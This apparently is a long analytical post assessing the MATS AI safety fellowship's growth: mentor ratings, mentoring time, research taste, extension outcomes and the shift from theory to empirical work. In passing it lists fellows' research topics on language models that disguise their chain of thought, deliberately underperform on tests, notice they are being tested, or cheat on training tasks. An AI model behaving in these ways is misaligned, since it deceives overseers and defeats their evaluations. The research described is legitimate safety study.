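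A higher rate could also reflect MATS's shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, since experiments on language models usually produce a paper sooner than attempts at a new theory. A count of papers doesn't distinguish a minor result from a discovery that changes the field. A fairer comparison would count the papers each cohort had produced 12 months after its program ended, and compare only fellows doing similar research.

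### What the scores leave out

Habryka asked whether MATS had each mentor's ratings of fellows over time. Without them, a rise in the average could come from better fellows or from more generous mentors. One mentor commented on the summer 2023 retrospective that they gave "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might have given the same people 9s.

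The mentors have changed a lot since then. MATS had 15 in summer 2023, ten of whom had also mentored in the previous cohort, and now has about 100 per cohort. If a third of the fellows were rated by mentors who gave everybody one point more than stricter mentors would, the average would rise by 0.33 even if the fellows were no better. That is as large as the whole improvement from MATS 6.0 to MATS 9.0. MATS could check this by comparing only the ratings from mentors who took part in several cohorts.

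Even that comparison would miss some changes, because a mentor who judges fellows against others they have supervised recently will give similar scores if everyone gets slightly worse. Mentors also choose their own fellows and must endorse them for an extension, so they have reasons to think well of them and to say so.

The four scores contain less information than they appear to. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the scores. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments tends to give high marks for everything else too. A good score for knowledge of AI safety may therefore mean only that the mentor liked the fellow's work, so the averages cannot show whether fellows now understand the danger from AI less well.

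Reviewers also grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the program, but their grades correlated only weakly with the mentor evaluations. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports a correlation of 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The grades did not predict publications either. They may be mostly noise, or reviewers and mentors may value different things. For example, a plan can make a good case for reducing the danger from AI even if its author is slow at running experiments.

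Kidd and Habryka value different things. They largely agree about what has changed at MATS but disagree about whether it makes the fellows better or worse. Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted little besides skill in machine learning and MATS had become good at finding people who had it. Kidd said this was basically correct. He wrote that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research and much less about knowledge of strategy, and he considered that a good thing.

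One MATS mentor was not convinced that concern about extinction was the right thing to look for in technical researchers. He preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and he did not get the sense that many fellows wanted this. A large majority of the projects at the latest poster session he had seen struck him as fairly shallow, though he admitted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months.

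Another commenter defended the emphasis on technical skill, arguing that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out and need people who can handle complicated experiments. The commenter added that someone can build useful research tools without believing that AI threatens humanity. Habryka replied that a training program cannot control what people do after they leave, so their motivation is its best means of influencing the outcome.

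The commenter still thought mentors should have a large say in whom they take, but came to accept that a mentor is likely to choose whoever will get the current project done. MATS might need to correct for this by also weighing what applicants are likely to do in the long run. With more than 17 applicants for every offer, it could probably select for motivation without giving up much technical skill, provided it found a test that was hard to fake.

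Kidd expects mentors to care more about strategy again as AI takes over more of the work that Iterators do. If they do, they may give lower scores to the kind of fellow they rate highly today, and the averages would fall even though the fellows had not changed.

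## Whether mentoring and research taste hold up

A growing program can weaken its mentoring by giving mentors more fellows than they have time for, or by accepting worse mentors. Mentors at MATS have fewer fellows each than they used to, but it is much harder to tell whether the newer mentors are as good as the earlier ones. Three months may also be too short to teach research taste, however good the mentor is.

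### Time with a mentor

The number of mentors at MATS has grown much faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 15 mentors for 60 fellows in summer 2023 and 100 mentors for 120 fellows by summer 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
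| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS reports a total of 20 mentors for winter 2023–24 but names 23, which would make the ratio 2.7 fellows per mentor. The trend is clear with either count. But some listed mentors give the program far more time than others. If five researchers supervise five fellows as a team, the ratio is one to one even if one researcher does most of the supervising.

Fellows in winter 2023–24 told MATS that their mentors spent an average of 3 hours a week communicating with them, with a median of 2. Mentors with about three fellows each would have needed around nine hours a week, or less if they met several fellows together. With 1.2 fellows each, they could give every fellow the same 3 hours in under four hours a week. The average mentor could therefore spend much less time on mentoring without reducing the time each fellow gets. MATS now tells fellows to expect at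 least an hour a week, but it has not published a newer average.

The ratio also doesn't show how unevenly fellows are divided among mentors. Suppose nine mentors have one fellow each and a tenth has eleven. The program has two fellows per mentor, but the average fellow is in a group of 6.5, because 11 of the 20 share one mentor. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda took 10 of the 63 fellows. According to MATS, the median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25.

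About three quarters of fellows also stay with their mentors after a cohort ends, usually for at least six months, so the average fellow needs about 7.5 months of supervision. A mentor who takes one fellow from every cohort will supervise an average of 1.25 fellows at a time if there are two cohorts a year, and almost 1.9 if there are three. The move to three cohorts could therefore increase a mentor's workload by half without changing the number of fellows per mentor in each cohort, unless mentors skip some cohorts.

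When mentors take on too much, their own research usually suffers first, so a survey of fellows would not show most of the effect. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of mentors said that adding another fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20 percent said it would have taken time from their other fellows.

MATS reported that fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average in summer 2023 and 8.1 in winter 2023–24. MATS still collects these ratings and uses them to evaluate returning mentors, according to the job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). But it does not appear to have published averages for any later cohort, a period in which the number of mentors rose from about 20 to 100.

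The average of 8 also includes very different experiences. One fellow in winter 2023–24 had a mentor who read their updates every day and sent ideas several times a week. Another worked remotely, met their mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end, and did the project mostly alone. In that cohort, 38 percent named mentoring as the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others chose their peers.

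### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and turned down about two in summer 2023. For winter 2024–25 it accepted 38 of 87 mentor applicants, or 44 percent. About 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025, and a commenter who counted the mentors on MATS's website estimated that it had accepted 47 percent. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* gives a rate of 27 percent for winter 2026.

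These rates don't show that mentors were getting better, because nobody has published evidence on whether the applicants were equally good each time. MATS also accepted more mentors in total, going from 57 in summer 2025 to 100 in summer 2026, so at least 43 of the 2026 mentors had not mentored the previous summer.

For winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 took part. The 12 worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and funders. Each adviser gave a rating from 1 to 10 to the mentor applicants whose field they knew, and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. Advisers also stated how confident they were and declared any conflicts of interest. All but one of the applicants got ratings from at least three advisers.

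MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research. It set these cutoffs partly to fill its 80 planned places for fellows, so they are not a fixed standard. If a program wants more fellows and the mentor applicants are no better, it can reach its target by accepting more mentors rated 6.

The 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS wanted 223 fellows between them, almost three times as many as it planned to admit. MATS still fell short of its plan, with 77 fellows, because some of the mentors it accepted took fewer than it offered them and it could not fully make up the difference from its waiting list. It may therefore have fewer good mentors in reserve than its low acceptance rate suggests.

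The advisers can judge an applicant's research more easily than their mentoring. For people who have mentored before, MATS also uses ratings from fellows and research managers, but first-time mentors have none. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 named mentors were new.

One commenter objected that outsiders could not judge a process that relied on unnamed advisers. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity so that they would rate people honestly, but it later named the ten who agreed to be named, including Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn. Active researchers supply the ratings, which partly addresses Oliver Habryka's complaint that MATS's staff are not strong researchers, but the staff still choose the advisers and make the final decisions. In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone with real taste in AI safety research to run the process three or four times a year. The job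 includes seeking out mentors as well as reviewing those who apply.

Some MATS mentors are former fellows, such as Jesse Hoogland of the research organization Timaeus, whom The Cognitive Revolution mentions among the program's alumni. MATS has not published how many. A large number would mean that the program is already producing the supervisors the field lacks, but it could also mean that many fellows are learning from people with only two or three years in the field.

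Mentoring for MATS also trains the mentors. Mentors in winter 2023–24 estimated that they had become 18 percent better at mentoring. One planned to supervise two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two, and thought MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. If that is typical, a cohort with many new mentors may get somewhat worse supervision, but the field will have more experienced supervisors afterwards.

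### What research managers add

MATS made research managers a standard part of the program in winter 2023–24, after a trial with fellows supervised by the researcher Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. Perez then got a written summary, which he said gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

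*About my Job*, by a research manager who worked in MATS's London office in 2025, describes a half-hour weekly meeting with each fellow and about an hour of follow-up work. The manager helps the fellow set goals, comments on drafts and job applications, and prepares the fellow for meetings with the mentor. The mentor still provides most of the research guidance. Managers also have to challenge fellows' plans, because too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments.

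Fellows may also tell a research manager about problems they would hide from their mentor, because mentors decide whether to endorse them for an extension. In winter 2023–24, one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after hearing from the research manager what the fellows wanted.

The evidence that research managers help comes mostly from people's own estimates. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 14 percent on average, with a median of 10 percent. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, reported a later average of 18 percent in a post for MATS. He calculated that a manager with about six fellows adds roughly as much research as one more fellow would. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. Fellows cannot know how much they would have done without the help, and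 those who like their manager may overestimate the benefit.

Other programs give each manager more people. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes a manager meeting weekly with each of 10 to 15 fellows per cohort. Under Filan's calculation, a GovAI manager would be worth two or more extra fellows, but only if each fellow benefits as much from a smaller share of the manager's time.

Research managers seem to save mentors little time. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor gained four productive hours over ten weeks. Supervising one fellow for the median 2 hours a week takes 20 hours over those ten weeks, so the time saved would cover a fifth of the supervision for another fellow. A mentor would need to save 30 hours to go from three fellows to 4.5 without giving anyone less attention.

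The saving is small partly because research managers do things that many mentors would have left undone. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57 percent answered "probably not." Research managers therefore add to the support fellows get, but they do not let each mentor take many more fellows. They may also need more research experience, as 40 percent of the mentors who worked with one suggested.

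### Evidence from other sciences

Academic research on mentoring gives some support to small groups. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. Those whose supervisors trained few students later trained 37 percent more students of their own than expected. The number of students a mathematician trained was correlated with other measures of academic success.

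*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) found advantages in both big and small groups, depending on the measure of success. It counts people as having survived in science if they train at least one student within 25 years of graduating, and everyone else as a dropout, even if they keep publishing. A former fellow who did excellent safety research at an AI company for decades but trained no students would therefore count as a dropout.

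The quality of the mentor may matter more than the size of the group. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* summarizes a study by Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in which scientists whose mentors later won prizes were two to four times as likely as their peers to win prizes or achieve similar distinction. Outstanding mentors may attract outstanding students, so mentoring need not explain the whole difference. But if mentoring explains even part of the difference, MATS could lose more by accepting weaker mentors than it gains by giving each one fewer fellows.

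*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020), a study of over 95,000 scientists, found that doctoral students benefited from having more than one supervisor. Students whose supervisors had more varied expertise were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none. The benefit of having more than one supervisor is encouraging for MATS streams in which a team supervises the fellows, and for people who take two fellowships with different mentors.

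Later mentors may also matter more than early ones. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors did. If AI safety works the same way, the manager in a fellow's first job could matter more than the MATS mentor, and the shortage of supervisors at employers would do more harm than a slightly weaker fellowship.

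*How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) examines people with career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. They linked their research mentors to publications and grants, but career and personal benefits more often came from coaches and other kinds of mentor. MATS divides the work between mentors and research managers in much the same way. The finding gives little reason to think a research manager can replace a mentor who knows the subject.

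These effect sizes do not carry over to fellowships, because fellows spend far less time with their mentors. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 50 weeks a year, spends 250 hours with them over five years. The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 had about 20 hours with a mentor during the main program. The studies also all report correlations, and most follow academic careers, while many fellows want to work at companies and nonprofits.

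### How people learn research taste

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate their own research taste and described what the scores meant. A 3 meant the fellow was seldom confident about when to drop a research direction. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions independently. A 10 meant they could lead a research team.

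Over the ten-week program, the fellows' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points, less than their ratings of their technical skill (1.53) and knowledge of the field (1.93). Halfway through, mentors gave the fellows an average of 7.2 for taste, close to the level of an independent researcher. These ratings are some evidence of learning, but people are poor judges of their own taste, and a fellow who learns how hard research is may rate their taste lower even as it improves.

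Scores for research taste cannot be tracked through the years of growth. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* lists the four scores that mentors have given fellows since summer 2024, and none is for taste. The steady mentor evaluations from 2024 to 2026 therefore provide little evidence on whether fellows' taste has held up.

Neel Nanda's training for prospective fellows in winter 2023–24 shows how an experienced researcher tries to teach research taste. For the first three weeks, Nanda did research live, brainstormed open problems and lectured. The trainees read papers together, worked on research problems in pairs and discussed whether interpretability is useful at all. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, and Nanda accepted 10 of the 30 trainees, mainly based on how they did in the sprint. The trainees watched an expert decide what to try next before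 they had to make such decisions themselves. Itamar Pres, who took the training in summer 2023, came away more confident in their intuitions but also more skeptical.

In summer 2023, some mentors told fellows to change direction often to develop better taste, even if it meant finishing less. A fellow who starts a new project every two weeks can test six project choices in 12 weeks, while one who stays with the same project tests only one but also learns what it takes to finish.

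Most fellows need something to show employers. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, more than 60 percent considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in the field. MATS thought that this cohort had concentrated more on publishable projects than the previous one, which had changed direction repeatedly. This focus probably helped fellows get jobs, but it gave them less practice in choosing what to work on.

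A good paper is also weak evidence of a fellow's taste, because the mentor may have chosen the project. A commenter on the summer 2023 retrospective pointed out that a fellow could produce excellent work from ready-made projects without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a fellow's project, and some assigned the topic. One fellow said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction. The mentor clearly had good taste, but the fellow might still have struggled to choose the next project alone.

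Close supervision can therefore improve a project while teaching the fellow less. Another fellow that winter thought having a hands-off mentor had been great for intellectual freedom, but still wanted the mentor to be more involved. So having fewer fellows per mentor will improve fellows' research taste only if mentors use the extra time to explain their decisions and let fellows make some of their own.

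### Testing for taste

Applicants who took the summer 2026 version of MATS's research-taste admissions test evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Streams could choose whether to use the test, and 393 applicants took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 47 percent of those whose answers exceeded expectations got onto at least one mentor's list of people to accept, compared with 12 percent of those whose answers fell below expectations.

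A random applicant on a mentor's list had a 63 percent chance of having scored higher on the research taste test than a random applicant on no list. The equivalent figure for the overall application score was 62 percent, and the two scores were almost unrelated. Combining them should therefore predict mentors' choices better than using either alone, raising the figure to about 68 percent if both scores are normally distributed.

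However, mentors who asked for the test presumably looked at the results, so a high score may have helped people get listed. The comparison also measures only whom mentors wanted, not who later chose good projects. The summer 2026 fellows have now finished the main program, so MATS could check this, but it would first need mentors to rate research taste again.

Another reason for doubt is that the 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI on the test averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. AI help is apparently enough for a top score, even though current models still have trouble choosing and planning research. The test may therefore reward a well-written critique of someone else's idea more than the ability to come up with a good one. Mentors listed only three of the 24, so most of the applicants MATS caught gained little.

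Employers can judge research taste more simply, by watching someone work. They told MATS Research that taste was perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to develop. Some of them consider three months too short, and the extension gives them more time.

### Results of the extension

The extension tests fellows' independence better than the main program does, because mentors are less involved. Fellows from the spring 2024 extension told MATS that later fellows should expect to be much more independent and have a plan in case their mentor is absent. The extension now accounts for most of the time fellows spend at MATS, so the average weekly mentor hours in the main program overstate how closely fellows are supervised overall.

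In spring 2024, 36 fellows continued for four months after their ten-week main program. Almost all felt that ten weeks had been just long enough to build momentum, and that they were still far from publishable results. The autumn 2026 cohort also had a ten-week main program, so the extension is especially important for its fellows.

About 75 percent of the 36 published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS gives conflicting figures for how many had a peer-reviewed paper, either 57 percent of the whole group or 57 percent of those who published anything, which would be 43 percent of the group. Fellows split evenly between those who had done less than they hoped, as much as they hoped, and more.

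MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of them about five months later. Three had no paid position, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. MATS thought moving from a supervised program to a job in industry was a common difficulty. With so few respondents, these results show what could go wrong in 2024 but can't be used to estimate how often it happens now.

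MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* has newer publication data, from May 2026. The table shows the share of former fellows with at least one publication.

| Cohort | Main program only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |

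In every cohort, fellows who took an extension were more likely to have published than those who didn't. They had more funded time to finish their papers, but MATS had also picked them partly on their mentors' recommendations, so many of them would have published more anyway. The lower rates for cohort 8 mostly reflect how recent it is.

In cohort 6, the publication rate was 32 points higher among fellows who took an extension than among those who didn't. If the extension itself caused most of that gap, a cohort's overall rate should rise as more of its fellows stay on. The share who took an extension rose from 44 percent in cohort 6 to 63 percent in cohort 7, which would have raised the overall publication rate by about 6 points if the extension caused the whole gap. The rate rose by only 1 point, but cohort 7 had had about six months less to publish. The groups are too small to show how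 much of the gap comes from selection.

MATS's *Extension Program Manager* says that fellows typically finish the extension with at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference and a job lined up. But in the 2025 survey of former fellows in MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?*, only half of the 12 respondents who had taken an extension after cohort 6 reported a paper at a top conference, as did 30 percent of the 20 from cohort 7. The cohort 7 group had barely had time to finish an extension, and conferences take months to accept papers. However, successful fellows are more likely to respond, so the true rates at the time may have been even lower.

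When deciding on extension places in spring 2024, MATS considered whether fellows had won their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, because it valued this as an external evaluation of their research. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. MATS now provides the money itself and relies on the mentor's evaluation and its own review. Fellows no longer have to spend part of a short program raising money, but employers can no longer treat a place in the extension as a sign that an outside funder also thought the research worth funding.

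## Whether growth narrows the research agenda

A program that doubles in size can spread its fellows over more questions or put twice as many people on already popular ones. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS said it chose mentors to build a "diverse portfolio of research bets," which might pay off even if some agendas failed. It also worried that taking too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the field.

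### How growth could narrow research

Fellows mostly get their research questions from their mentors. For summer 2026, MATS pooled many of its empirical mentors in a "megastream," in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows can pitch ideas too, but they usually work on a mentor's idea and often end up at one of those organizations. A popular mentor can also spread a single approach widely. By summer 2026, Neel Nanda had worked with about 60 of the 446 people who had been through MATS, or about 13 percent.

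Admissions can favor people who already work on the mentors' topics. In the empirical track that summer, research skills made up half of each applicant's overall score. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field therefore needed a 100 to match a 60 from someone with direct experience. The rule helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but it disadvantages applicants who might bring new methods from other fields.

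Short programs also favor experiments over mathematical theory, which may produce nothing for years. Most technical employers reinforce this because they want people to run experiments within an existing agenda.

Funders also influence the choice of topics. In 2023–24, MATS could support more fellows if funders were enthusiastic about its mentors, so choosing a mentor whom funders doubted could leave it with fewer places. The biographies that MATS published for autumn 2026 include three biosecurity mentors who work for Coefficient Giving, the main funder. They know the subject well, but are likely to suggest questions that Coefficient Giving already considers important.

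Growth does not narrow research if every agenda grows at the same rate. Suppose a field starts with 100 experimental and 100 theoretical researchers, and the experimental group grows by 30 percent a year while the theoretical group grows by 10 percent. After eight years there are about 816 experimental researchers and 214 theoretical ones. Theory's share has fallen from 50 to 21 percent, even though the number of people working on it has more than doubled.

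Kidd says Connectors followed this pattern too, becoming more numerous but a smaller share of fellows. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, he credited the rise in their number to a measure of research diversity that MATS uses in choosing mentors. He gave no counts, but it is plausible that their number rose while their share fell. MATS cohorts grew from 60 fellows in summer 2023 to 98 in summer 2025, so the number of Connectors would have risen as long as their share fell by less than 39 percent.

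### The mentors MATS dropped

A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and now had many new mentors working on easy but useless problems.

Kidd replied that the charge referred to two mentors. He thought both did important research and called the decision tough. MATS had consulted its mentor selection committee, which included experts in the two mentors' field, and considered feedback from their past fellows. One mentor seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Kidd had offered to help both mentors hire people, and both had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

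The commenter confirmed that these were the two mentors they had meant and said they did not know the details. Five hours after posting the charge, they added a note calling it a very low-effort criticism without argument and saying it had received too many upvotes. They later wrote that singling out MATS had been a bit cruel and that the program supports good research overall. But they kept their main objection, that most of the alignment field has the wrong priorities and that Kidd has a responsibility to choose better than the field does.

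Two departures are weak evidence of a policy against difficult research, especially if fellows had complained about the mentoring. However, a committee can disadvantage unusual agendas unintentionally. MATS used a cutoff of 7 for winter 2024–25. An agenda that three advisers rate 10, 9 and 1 averages 6.7 and falls just short, while one that all three rate 7 reaches the cutoff. How well the process protects unusual work therefore depends on which mentors MATS accepts from those rated between 5 and 7.

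### How the mix of research has changed

MATS's published lists support Kidd's account of a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. The table below counts theoretical work in five cohorts, classifying mentors by the work they were best known for at the time, projects by their published summaries, and streams by the tracks MATS assigned them.

| Cohort | What the list contains | Mainly theoretical | Share |
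|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 16 mentors | 8 | 50% |
| Summer 2023 | 15 mentors | 3 | 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 mentors | 5 | 22% |
| Summer 2025 | 71 projects | 5 | 7% |
| Winter 2027 | 56 streams | 6 | 11% |

Eight of the mentors announced in SERI MATS (2022) were theorists: Stuart Armstrong, Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch, Rebecca Gorman, Vanessa Kosoy, Richard Ngo, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. The list in SERI MATS (2023) includes three: Clifton, Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar. In winter 2023–24 there were five: Clifton, Kosoy, David Dalrymple, Daniel Murfet and Caspar Oesterheld.

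Four other mentors in the 2022–23 list, including Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, and two in 2023–24 are hard to classify because they mixed theory with experiments. Counting them as theorists raises the shares to 75 and 30 percent, which is still a decline. The last two rows are harder to compare with the others, because a mentor can supervise several projects and a stream can have one mentor or dozens.

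The number of theorists has changed much less than their share. MATS had three to eight theoretical mentors in each of the early cohorts and has six theoretical streams for winter 2027, so theory's share has fallen mostly because other tracks grew. But MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* also lists four of those six streams under the empirical track, which leaves only Ngo's and the Alignment Research Center's in the theory track alone.

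The topics of empirical research have become more varied since early 2024. In winter 2023–24, 52 percent of fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and 37 percent featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) sorted the posters from two later cohorts under six headings:

| Topic | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 11 (15%) | 17 (31%) |
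| Oversight and control | 21 (30%) | 13 (24%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (20%) | 6 (11%) |
| Agency | 9 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
| Governance and strategy | 8 (11%) | 8 (15%) |
| Security | 8 (11%) | 4 (7%) |
| Total | 71 | 54 |

Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage they could do. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Agency is the heading closest to theory, but it also includes experiments. One of its nine posters in summer 2025 measured how language models negotiate with weaker models.

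One measure of variety is the chance that two posters picked at random share a topic. This was about 19 percent in summer 2025, equivalent to an even spread over 5.2 topics, and 21 percent in winter 2026, equivalent to 4.8. The winter 2023–24 presentations were equivalent to at most 3.2 topics, which assumes that those outside interpretability were split evenly among the other five headings. But MATS's interpretability count included any presentation that featured it, so the earlier cohort may have been somewhat more varied than this suggests.

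The headings can also make research look more varied than it is. At least six posters in summer 2025 were about whether people can trust a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or whether a model can disguise it. MATS put two of them under evaluations, one under interpretability and three under oversight and control. Those three headings accounted for about two thirds of the posters in both cohorts, and most of that work is experiments on language models.

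MATS has therefore become less dependent on interpretability, while the share of fellows doing theory has fallen. Someone who thinks experiments on current models can solve the main problems will consider this a healthier mix. The commenter who complained about the dropped mentors could object that the projects, though varied, avoid the hardest question.

### The programs' choices and the field's

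MATS may simply have followed the field. Capable language models became widely available around the time it began to grow, and they gave researchers something to experiment on. Some mentors changed direction while staying at MATS, so replacing mentors cannot explain those changes. Alex Turner was known for proofs about when AI systems would tend to seek power, but by summer 2025 his fellows were testing ways to stop language models from cheating on their training tasks. Nanda now uses simpler methods alongside interpretability when they suit the problem better.

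Another fellowship, ERA, has taken up some of the same topics. Its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists seven technical safety projects, including one on models that deliberately underperform on tests and another on models that notice they are being tested. MATS fellows presented work on both topics in 2025. The two programs may have chosen these topics because newer models made the problems more pressing, but they also draw on many of the same mentors and employers.

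ERA's overall mix leans much more toward governance than MATS's. ERA lists eight of its 24 projects under technical governance and nine under AI governance, for a combined 71 percent, while governance and strategy accounted for 15 percent of MATS's posters in winter 2026. A program can choose its own mix, and one that looks narrow by itself may be part of a varied set of programs.

MATS has also shown that it can resist demand. After winter 2023–24, it decided to take less mechanistic interpretability and add evaluations, oversight, control and governance, even though applicants and mentors were still very interested in interpretability. By summer 2025, the interpretability share was far lower. MATS could likewise have chosen to support more theory, so the field's change of direction does not fully explain the decline in theory.

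The theory track at MATS appears to have had more interested applicants than places in summer 2026. MATS reports that 687 people, or 31 percent of applicants, selected it, though they could select several tracks and some may have been only mildly interested. Of the theory applicants whom mentors reviewed, 33 percent got onto at least one mentor's list, compared with 23 percent for the empirical track. But only 48 percent of the theory applicants on a list received an offer, compared with 73 percent of the empirical ones.

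These groups overlap a good deal. At least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers had also selected the empirical track, and some of them probably joined empirical streams. The outcome is clearer for the 520 applicants who did not select the empirical track. Of these, 19 (3.7 percent) received offers, compared with 6.4 percent of everyone else. The gap could reflect weaker applications or fewer places, and MATS could find out which by comparing the number of places mentors wanted in each track with the number they got.

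MATS could separate its own effect from the field's by comparing its fellows' topics with those of new safety researchers who never did a fellowship. If theoretical work declined equally in both groups, the programs probably followed the field. They could still have sped up the change, because many fellows go on to hire and supervise others.

### New tracks and founders

MATS added two tracks in autumn 2026, one for biosecurity and one for founding and field-building. It launched the biosecurity track because AI is making dangerous biological work easier, and existing defenses can't adapt fast enough. The track covers six research areas, including the detection of new pathogens in genetic samples. One of that autumn's streams studies protective equipment and shelters against engineered diseases, which is far from anything MATS had listed before.

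For winter 2027, MATS lists nine biosecurity streams, 16 percent of the total. Its larger size probably made this easier, since a program with 15 mentors would have had to cut more of its existing research to fit them. As in its other tracks, MATS wants biosecurity projects to produce something concrete by the end of the program and to have a realistic chance of making a difference within 6 to 12 months. The new track therefore adds new questions but no more room for research that takes years.

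Founders could widen research by creating jobs outside existing agendas. MATS started its founding track because it believes there are more promising ideas than people able to lead them. Fellows build a new organization or program, with weekly advice from people who have done it before. MATS lists six streams in the track for winter 2027, with mentors from BlueDot Impact, Resolution and the AI-welfare organization Eleos, among others. Oliver Habryka, who strongly criticized MATS in 2025, is mentoring in both the founding track and the strategy track, a small sign that growth has made room for people who disagree with the program.

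New organizations do not necessarily pursue new ideas. Another commenter on Kidd's post agreed that the field undervalues building things, but thought the value lies in working on problems that others have neglected. They worried that Kidd's advice to circulate pitches, ask for feedback and apply to incubators would lead people to start the fifth company that tests models or the fourth interpretability lab.

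### Programs for neglected approaches

Kidd does not think the field is short of ideas. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he names eight agendas that he believes could absorb more people, from AI control to the safety of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. If ideas turn out to be scarce, he would fund many long shots, hoping a few succeed. He suggests prizes for new ideas and more "agenda incubators," programs in which participants develop their own agendas. His examples are Refine and a residency run by PIBBSS with Iliad, a group that promotes mathematical research on alignment. He also mentions an initiative for neglected approaches at the software company AE Studio.

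Such programs make sense even if most participants fail. Suppose an incubator takes 20 people, each with a 5 percent chance of starting an agenda that others later join. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, and it is still about a third if each person's chance is only 2 percent. A fellowship that judges people by the papers they have written after three months would count nearly all of the 20 as failures.

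The MATS Residency gives people more time, up to two years, because some of the basic problems take years of concentrated work, according to MATS. One of its tracks offers a two-year research post to capable people who do not fit an academic career. MATS has them write a proposal for their own agenda in the first four weeks, and the residency team reviews it, sometimes with outside advisers.

The residency has up to 30 places a year, while the fellowship could take 360, but the gap is smaller in research time. Thirty people staying two years would do 60 years of research, and 360 people on a 12-week program would do about 83, not counting extensions. The residency could therefore widen the range of research considerably if it backs agendas that the fellowship would turn down. It is less likely to do so if its reviewers prefer the same kinds of work as the committee that chooses MATS's mentors.

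### What happens in very large fields

Even if more people work on unusual ideas, others may not notice those ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied this problem by comparing how citations were distributed in years when a field published few papers and years when it published many. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

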